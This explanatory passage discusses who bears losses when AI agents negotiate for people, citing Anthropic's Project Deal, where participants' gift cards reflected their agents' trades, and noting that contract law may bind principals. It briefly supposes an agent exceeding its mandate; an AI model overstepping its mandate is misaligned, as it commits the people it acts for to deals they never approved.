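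In Project Deal, participants paid for their agents' bad deals, because Anthropic adjusted each person's $100 gift card up or down by the value of their trades. It is less clear who would bear the loss in ordinary commerce. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Courts could still apply ordinary contract law, which might bind people to the deals their agents make.

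It is safest to assume that the principal will bear the loss. A company that buys a negotiating agent can try to shift some of the loss to the supplier by agreeing beforehand on who pays if the agent exceeds its mandate. To show that the agent did so, the company would need the mandate, the approval and the full record of offers.
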